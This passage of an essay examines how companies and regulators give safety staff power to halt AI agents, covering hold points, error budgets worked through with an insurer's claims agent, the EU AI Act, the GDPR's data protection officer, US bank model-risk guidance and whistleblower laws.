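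Ayres and colleagues blame much of the resistance to health and safety staff on qualifications. Some 58% of these staff had no degree, compared with 5% of the commissioning engineers, and the researchers think that engineers with degrees take them less seriously. But qualifications did not predict hesitation or a poor view of the workplace once the researchers controlled for job. They reply that job and qualifications are too closely tied in their sample for any test to separate them. That is fair, but it also means that the data don't support their explanation over any other. AI safety engineers often have much the same education as the people who build the agent, so this disadvantage may not apply to them, though it might apply to a former compliance officer who has taken on AI duties.

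### Checkpoints that work must pass

If refusing is hard on people, a company could try to depend less on individual refusals. Ayres and colleagues recommend "hold points", fixed stages at which work may not continue until someone has signed. They would write these into contracts so that nobody can avoid them by pressuring an individual. They point to the quality engineers, who already use documented hold points and report less pushback.

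The comparison is suggestive, but the two jobs differ in other ways. A quality engineer often examines finished work, while a safety officer interrupts a crew in the middle of a job, which would annoy people regardless of the paperwork. Hold points also evidently did not stop the quality engineers from hesitating, because someone still has to decide to record the fault.

People also bypass checkpoints. The commissioning engineers' authority is part of the project's official sequence, but 36% of them said that informal work often began before the permits or risk assessments were in place. A building-site permit is a document, and workers can start without it. Release software that blocks unsigned versions of an agent is harder to bypass, so the evidence on hold points may understate how well they would work for agents, at least for changes that pass through that software.

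### Error budgets

Software companies have gone further and written rules that require a halt when a measurement reaches a set limit. The best known is the error budget, made popular by Google's site reliability engineers, who keep its online services running. The company decides how much failure it will accept. If a service should answer 99.9% of requests correctly and receives 10 million in four weeks, its budget is 10,000 failures. A bad release that causes 7,000 failures leaves 3,000 for the rest of the period. When the budget is gone, the team stops releasing new features and works on reliability until the service meets its target again.

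The rule limits both sides. While any budget remains, the reliability engineers cannot use it to block a release just because the release makes them nervous. A product manager who dislikes vetoes may find this easier to accept than a safety engineer's open-ended right to refuse.

The insurer could give its claims agent a budget. If it accepts wrong payments on 1% of claims and the agent handles 5,000 claims a week, the budget is 200 wrong payments every four weeks. If the true error rate is 2%, as in the original test, the agent makes 100 wrong payments a week and uses up the budget in two weeks. At 4%, the budget lasts one week. In either case, the insurer has lost about 60,000 dollars by the time the rule takes effect, so it must be willing to lose that much to find out how good its agent is.

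The insurer would have to change one part of the rule. It should require switching off the payment tool instead of freezing releases, and it should still allow the release that fixes the fault. A freeze makes sense when new versions cause most of the failures, but here the problem is the version already in use, which would keep paying claims during a freeze.

The insurer also has to count the agent's mistakes. A web service records most of its own failures, but a wrong payment looks like any other until somebody checks it. Suppose the insurer has people check 250 randomly chosen claims a week, or 1,000 in four weeks. On average, they would find 10 wrong payments if the agent is exactly at its 1% limit and 20 if it is at twice the limit. If the rule restricts the agent at 15 or more, chance alone will restrict an agent exactly at its limit about 8% of the time and let one at twice the limit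 continue about 10% of the time. A lower trigger would catch more bad agents but also restrict more acceptable ones. Checking more claims would reduce both kinds of error, but the insurer would have to pay for the extra work.

### Whether a rule spares people the confrontation

A rule like this mostly moves the argument to before the launch. The safety engineer and the product manager still have to agree on the 1%, on what counts as a wrong payment and on the trigger of 15, but they can do so when neither of them knows whether the rule will ever apply. It is much easier for a manager to agree in March that 15 errors is too many than to agree in June that his own agent should stop. When the count reaches 15, the engineer can point to the limit the manager signed, without having to persuade him that she is right or risk the friendship by seeming to accuse him of carelessness.

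Some confrontation will remain. The manager may say that three of the 15 payments were correct, that the limit was always too strict, or that the agent should keep paying through a busy holiday week. If he can grant himself an exception, the engineer can only advise him, as at level 2. For the rule to have any force, someone outside the product team must decide on exceptions, and the insurer should record each one. The rule then works much like level 3, except that approval depends on the count, so the engineer does not have to withhold a signature.

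Engineers may also come to rely on the count instead of their own judgement. An engineer who sees something alarming while the count is still below the limit may feel that she has no right to object. The insurer can prevent this by letting her halt the agent for other reasons too, but each time she does, she faces the kind of dispute that the rule was meant to avoid.

Of these arrangements, the error budget is the easiest to transfer to AI agents, because agents are software and produce logs. It works for mistakes that are frequent, cheap and easy to recognise, such as payments without proof, but not for failures as serious as emailing a customer's medical file to a stranger. One such failure is too many, and the count would stay at zero until it happened. An error budget also misses failures that nobody has decided to count. If the insurer's budget covers wrong payments but not wrong refusals,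 the product team can stay within it by making the agent refuse more claims, leaving honest customers unpaid.

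## What law and regulators require of companies that use AI

The law rarely requires a company to give its safety staff a veto or an error budget, though the company may choose to. The rule that came closest was a 2011 guide for American banks, under which certain staff were supposed to have authority to restrict a faulty model. Regulators withdrew it in April 2026, and its replacement excludes agents. Most other rules either make the company responsible for stopping a dangerous system and let it choose who does so, or protect an adviser who has no power to stop one.

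The levels below are a rough reading of each rule against the four-level scale.

| Rule | Who can stop the system | Protection for that person or adviser | Level |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems (from December 2027) | The company must suspend use; its human overseers need "authority" | None | 3 for a running system, none for a launch |
| GDPR, data protection officer | Not the officer | Strong | 2 |
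| US bank guidance of 2011 (withdrawn) | Staff who control model risk | Some | 3 |
| US bank guidance of 2026 (excludes agents) | Not specified | Some | 2 |
| British workplace safety law | A government inspector | Some | 1 or 2 |
| Whistleblower laws | Nobody | Against retaliation | None |

### The EU AI Act's duties for deployers

The AI Act's heaviest duties apply to systems it classes as high-risk. Under *Article 26*, a company that uses such a system must follow the provider's instructions, monitor the system and keep its logs for at least six months. It must also assign human oversight to people with "the necessary competence, training and authority", and support them.

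Article 26 doesn't define that authority, but Article 14, which is addressed to providers, suggests what it includes. A provider must design a high-risk system so that the overseer can disregard or reverse its output and can interrupt it with a stop button or something similar. An overseer who isn't allowed to press the button would seem to lack the authority that Article 26 requires. This is probably the best legal argument in Europe for a right to stop a running agent. That right would be level 3 at most, because Article 26 doesn't prevent a senior manager from overruling the overseer.

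The overseer doesn't have to be a safety specialist, however. Article 26 preserves the company's freedom to organise its own staff, so a bank could choose a loan officer, or even the product manager who wants the agent to succeed. The overseer gets no special reporting line and no protection from dismissal. The oversight duty applies once a system is in use, so it gives nobody the right to refuse a launch.

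If a company has reason to think that using the system as instructed may endanger people's health, safety or fundamental rights, it must also tell the provider and the authorities without undue delay and suspend use of the system. Article 26 places this duty on the company but doesn't specify who inside the company makes the decision.

The AI Act could still help an adviser a good deal. Suppose a bank's safety engineer finds that an agent scoring loan applicants rejects people with foreign surnames twice as often as others with the same income and debts. She sends the product manager a memo. He might otherwise weigh the finding against his lending target and carry on, but under the Act her memo is evidence that the bank had reason to suspend the agent. The maximum fine for ignoring the duty to suspend it is 15 million euros or 3% of the bank's worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. She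 is still at level 2, but he now has to explain to the bank's lawyers why he disagrees with her. He may reply that one month of data is too little and ask for another, and Article 26 doesn't specify how much evidence is enough.

Banks and other financial firms also get a concession that lets them fulfil the monitoring duty by complying with the internal governance rules in EU financial law. It mentions only monitoring, so the duty to suspend presumably still applies to them.

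### Which agents are high-risk, and when the duties start

Annex III lists most high-risk uses. Shumaker's *EU AI Act* (2026), a law firm's summary, gives recruitment, credit scoring and law enforcement as examples. The list also covers some uses in education, critical infrastructure, border control and the courts. A second group, under Annex I, is AI in products that already need safety approval, such as medical devices.

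Many ordinary agents fall outside both groups. The insurer's claims agent probably does, because Annex III covers insurance only where AI assesses risk or sets prices for life and health policies. If so, the insurer would have no duty under Article 26 to suspend the agent, no matter how many claims it paid without proof of loss. A retailer's shopping assistant also falls outside, but an agent that ranks the retailer's job applicants is covered. The same safety engineer could therefore cite the law to support her concerns about the recruitment agent but not about the shopping assistant.

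Under Article 6(3), a system whose use is on the list may not count as high-risk if it only does a narrow or preparatory task and poses no significant risk of harm, but one that profiles people always counts. The provider makes this assessment and must document it, so a deployer's safety staff may find that a supplier has already decided whether a system is high-risk.

The EU narrowed its AI rules for products in July 2026. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), usually called the Digital Omnibus on AI, clarifies that a "safety component" must be intended to prevent or reduce risks to people or property. AI used solely for automation, convenience or user assistance doesn't qualify merely because it is part of a regulated product.

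The Omnibus also postponed the high-risk duties, which had been due to apply to Annex III systems on 2 August 2026. It entered into force on 27 July, according to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026). Article 26 will now apply to Annex III systems from 2 December 2027 and to Annex I systems from 2 August 2028, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 26*. The European Union attributed the delay to late technical standards and slow preparation by national authorities.

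Until Article 26 takes effect in December 2027, a deployer's safety staff can cite it only as a future requirement. That is a decent argument for building an oversight process now, but a weak one for halting an agent this week.

Companies that deploy AI used to have to ensure that staff who work with it understood it well enough. They now only have to take measures to support that understanding, and a training course would probably be enough. This duty already applies to every deployer, but neither version gives anyone a say over a deployment.

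### The data protection officer

Since 2018, the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) has required public authorities to appoint a data protection officer. Companies must also appoint one if their core business involves large-scale monitoring of people or large-scale use of sensitive data such as health records.

Few employees are better protected than a data protection officer. Under Article 38 of the GDPR, the employer may not instruct the officer on how to do the job, or dismiss or penalise the officer for doing it. The officer reports directly to the highest level of management, and the company must involve the officer properly and in good time in everything to do with personal data. These rules cover most of what Hopkins wants for safety specialists. They would also have dealt with late consultation and the personal risk of objecting, two of the AI ethics staff's main complaints.

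Yet the officer can't stop anything. Under Article 39, the officer advises the company, monitors its compliance and deals with the regulator. A company that plans a risky use of personal data must assess the risks and seek the officer's advice, but it can reject that advice. European regulators recommend that a company write down its reasons for doing so. The officer is therefore at level 2, though with far more independence than most people at level 3.

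Giving a data protection officer a veto over AI agents could create a conflict of interest. In a 2023 case about the German company X-FAB Dresden, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that the officer may not hold another role that involves deciding why and how the company processes personal data. An officer who approved agents might be making that kind of decision, and would then have to check it impartially. Internal auditors avoid management decisions for the same reason. In 2020, Belgium's regulator fined a company 50,000 euros because its data protection officer also headed compliance, risk management and audit.

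Many privacy professionals have taken on AI governance duties, and some of them are presumably data protection officers. If one of these officers also has to sign off agents that handle customer records, the company could undermine the independence the GDPR requires. It would be safer for a colleague to sign off and the officer to advise.

The officer's strongest power is the ability to consult the regulator, which can order a company to stop processing data. A product manager who knows this may take the officer's advice more seriously than the officer's rank would suggest.

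The data protection officer's remit also covers the wrongful refusal of honest claims, which companies have little financial reason to fix. The GDPR restricts fully automated decisions that significantly affect someone, and it often entitles that person to a human review. The officer could object to wrongful refusals on this ground, but would have little to say about claims the agent pays without proof. The safety engineer's best argument is the cost to the insurer, which applies to those payments but much less to wrongful refusals.

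There is little evidence of what data protection officers achieve. In 2023, 25 European data protection authorities sent questionnaires to organisations and their officers and received more than 17,000 replies. The European Data Protection Board published the results in January 2024. Most officers said they received no instructions on how to do their job. But the authorities found that some lacked resources, had conflicting duties or did not report to top management, all contrary to the GDPR. The survey was mainly about the officers' position, so it is weak evidence of how many decisions they changed.

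For *Privacy on the Ground* (2015), Bamberger and Mulligan interviewed privacy officers in five countries before the GDPR. They found senior officers with real influence over business decisions in Germany and the United States. Germany had long required independent data protection officers, but the United States had no general requirement of that kind, so a legally protected post may help but American officers gained influence without it. The researchers attributed much of that influence to an active regulator and the fear of bad publicity. In France and Spain, the job was more about formal compliance.

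### Effective challenge at American banks

Banks use quantitative models to decide whom to lend to, how to price investments and how much capital to hold. In 2011, two American bank supervisors, the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), asked for "effective challenge" of these models in their *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management*. They meant critical analysis by objective, informed people who can find a model's weaknesses and get them fixed.

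Effective challenge depended on three conditions:

- *Incentives.* The people checking a model should be separate from those who built it, and their pay should reward good criticism.
- *Competence.* They need enough technical knowledge to find the faults, and should know the business that uses the model.
- *Influence.* They need explicit authority, stature in the organisation and support from senior managers, because otherwise nobody has to act on what they find.

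The supervisors explained why a model's users couldn't be trusted to do this alone. Users are less likely to question a result that works in their favour, and may conclude that a model is safe because its decisions look profitable. For example, a claims manager may not question an agent that refuses too many claims, because the refusals save the company money.

The guidance said that validators, the staff who tested a model, should have explicit authority to challenge its developers and take their findings higher. If they found significant deficiencies, the bank should bar the model's use until it had fixed them, or allow it only under very tight constraints. If the deficiencies were too severe to fix, the bank should reject the model. The staff who controlled model risk were to "have the authority to restrict the use of models". That puts them at level 3, since the guidance did not specify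 who could overrule them. A validator who could only challenge and escalate was closer to level 2.

The Federal Reserve and OCC also suggested recognising influence by "a pattern of actual instances" in which validation had changed a model or its use. This is close to the test proposed earlier for telling a real safety post from one that exists for show, and a bank could fail it even with an impressive organisation chart.

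### The 2026 replacement

On 17 April 2026, the federal bank supervisors rescinded this guidance and issued a shorter text. The Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* keeps the phrase "effective challenge" and sets similar conditions for it. Challengers should have expertise, enough independence to stay objective, and the standing and influence to bring about change. The new text drops the sentence about authority to restrict models and the advice to reject a model with severe deficiencies. A bank with an urgent business need may use a model before validation is finished, with suitable controls.

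The new text also puts less weight on structure. The Federal Reserve says the quality of validation depends on the rigour of the review, not on how the bank organises its risk staff. Hopkins would disagree, although under the 2011 guidance examiners were also supposed to judge independence by results.

The new guidance is also meant for fewer banks. The FDIC's copy of the old guidance, *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2024), generally covered banks with at least $1 billion in assets, while the new version is mainly for banks with more than $30 billion. The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026) adds that supervisors will not criticize a bank merely for failing to follow the guidance. They can still act if poor management of models leads to a violation of law or an unsafe or unsound practice.

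The new guidance excludes generative and agentic AI as "novel and rapidly evolving". An opinion piece in American Banker, *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered* (2026), complains that bankers now have to sort out many concerns about agents themselves.

The new guidance may change less for agents than it appears. The 2011 guidance defined a model as something that produces quantitative estimates. A fraud score qualified, but an agent that answers emails and changes addresses arguably didn't. For methods outside the definition, the 2011 guidance called only for "a rigorous control process". The new guidance likewise leaves agents to a bank's own risk management and governance. A bank can still apply the old rules to its agents, and a bank that wrote them into its own policies may well have kept them. A model-risk officer at such a bank still has the right to stop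 an agent, but management can now remove that right with less fear of the bank's examiner.

### What examiners ask about agents

Supervisors have paid some attention to agents. In June 2026, The Financial Express' *US bank regulators ramp up scrutiny of AI use at financial companies* reported, citing unnamed sources, that regulators were questioning banks about their use of AI but were not yet being prescriptive.

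On 4 November, the OCC published *Super Intelligence* (2026), a framework for its examiners. The title is the agency's new term for what it used to call artificial intelligence. The framework is aimed mostly at generative and agentic systems, and examiners may use it to decide what to ask a bank. Its 16 components include human control over agents, accountability, resilience and independent challenge.

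The OCC's (2026) main principle, a sensible one, is that controls could become stricter as the consequences of an agent's failure grow, however simple the technology is. In its example, a basic rule-following agent that can initiate transactions could be riskier than a sophisticated model that only helps staff write internal drafts. Uses with more serious consequences may call for less autonomy, more direct human oversight and more independent validation.

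But Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026) points out that the framework sets no supervisory expectations for banks, so it can't by itself oblige a bank to give anyone a veto. At level 2, a safety engineer at a national bank can usefully tell a product manager that an examiner might ask who is able to stop his agent, but she can't tell him that the framework requires her signature.

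State agencies, rather than the OCC, supervise about 79% of American banks (Pape 2026, *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI*). In September, the agencies' umbrella group published questions, document lists and risk tiers that state examiners may use. Federal agencies spent the year excluding AI agents from their guidance, but some state attorneys general want Congress to move in the opposite direction and adopt binding rules (Pape 2026, *AGs warn Congress that AI threatens the financial system*).

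### Britain's 1974 safety law

Britain's Health and Safety at Work Act gave company safety advisers an indirect "legal hook". The act made employers responsible for protecting workers, and others affected by the work, as far as reasonably practicable. Regulations under the act, first made in 1992, required every employer to appoint competent people to help it comply. An adviser could therefore tell a site manager that the law required the company to have advice, and that the company might have to justify in court any decision to ignore it.

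Under the act, a government inspector who believes that an activity risks serious personal injury can issue a prohibition notice, and the employer must then stop the activity. A safety adviser has no such power unless the employer grants it, so the post sits at level 1 or 2. But the inspector's power gives managers more reason to follow the adviser, because an inspector might stop work at the whole site if they don't.

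British employment law also forbids employers to dismiss or otherwise punish employees for doing health and safety work they were assigned. This protection concerns risks to health and safety at work, so it wouldn't obviously help an AI safety engineer who objects to an agent that cheats customers.

### Whistleblower protection

Whistleblower laws protect people who report wrongdoing. A safety engineer who can go to a regulator without losing her job has more leverage in an argument with her manager, though these laws don't give anyone the authority to halt an agent.

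The EU's 2019 whistleblower directive protects workers who report breaches of EU law in areas such as data protection, consumer protection and financial services. Article 87 of the AI Act extends this protection to people who report breaches of the act, without distinguishing between staff of providers and deployers. But because of the postponement, a bank that assigns nobody to oversee its credit-scoring agent isn't breaching Article 26 until December 2027. An employee who reports this before then may have to find another law that the bank has broken to be protected.

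California's protection is much narrower. Its Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, signed in September 2025, applies to companies that train the largest models, and protects only employees whose work deals with the risk of critical safety incidents. Employees of an insurer that rents a model from such a company are not covered. They have to rely on the state's general whistleblower law, which protects reports of illegal conduct, but many careless deployments are legal.

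The AI Whistleblower Protection Act, a bill introduced in the US Senate in May 2025, would go further. It would protect people who report violations of federal law, or substantial dangers to public safety, public health or national security, that arise from the development, deployment or use of AI. Because it includes deployment and use, the bill would cover ordinary companies. However, an agent that wastes an insurer's money would probably not count as a danger to the public.

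Federal law already protects employees of American banks who tell a banking agency about a possible violation of law, gross mismanagement or a substantial danger to public health or safety. A bank's AI safety engineer may therefore be better protected than a retailer's, even though that law wasn't written with AI in mind.

### Do legal duties produce power or paperwork?

The AI ethics staff interviewed before 2024 found that legal requirements were their strongest argument. A legal duty makes it riskier for a manager to ignore advice, so it can give an adviser more influence even if the adviser's formal powers stay the same.

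The opposite claim is that companies respond to law by producing documents. In *Privacy Law's False Promise* (2020), the law professor Ari Waldman argues that many privacy programmes consist of symbols of compliance, such as assessments and paper trails, which do little for the people whose data they are meant to protect. The earlier studies of workplace safety staff and of fairness testing in regulated fields found similar behaviour.

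Some companies give overseers real authority and others give it only on paper, and the wording of a legal duty probably affects which they do. The AI Act requires an overseer with "authority", which a company can easily document without granting. A bank can put a loan officer's name on a form, send her on a short course and never tell her that she may stop the agent. An inspector might be satisfied with the form and the course certificate.

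Compliance with the duty to suspend is harder to fake because the company has to stop using the system at a particular time. Suppose the bank's engineer reports the problem with foreign surnames on 3 March, and the logs show that the agent kept scoring applicants in the same way until 20 May. An inspector can compare the dates and ask what happened in the 11 weeks between them. This works only if the engineer put her concern in writing, the bank kept both the memo and the logs, and someone inspects them.

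The duty could also backfire. If a written warning triggers a legal deadline, managers may prefer to hear warnings over the phone, and company lawyers may want to read the engineer's reports before anyone else does. She would then have less of a record than before the duty existed. Protection against retaliation reduces this danger a little, since she can insist on putting warnings in writing, but an employer can still make life unpleasant in many ways for someone it cannot dismiss.

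The 2011 bank guidance guarded against compliance that exists only on paper better than any of the rules now in force, because it invited examiners to check whether validation had changed any decisions. Suppose two banks each validate 50 models in a year and keep flawless records. Validators at the first bank restrict five models and send nine back for repair, while those at the second approve all 50. The second bank may simply build better models, but an examiner would have good reason to pick a few of them and ask the validators, without their managers present, whether they had wanted to refuse any.
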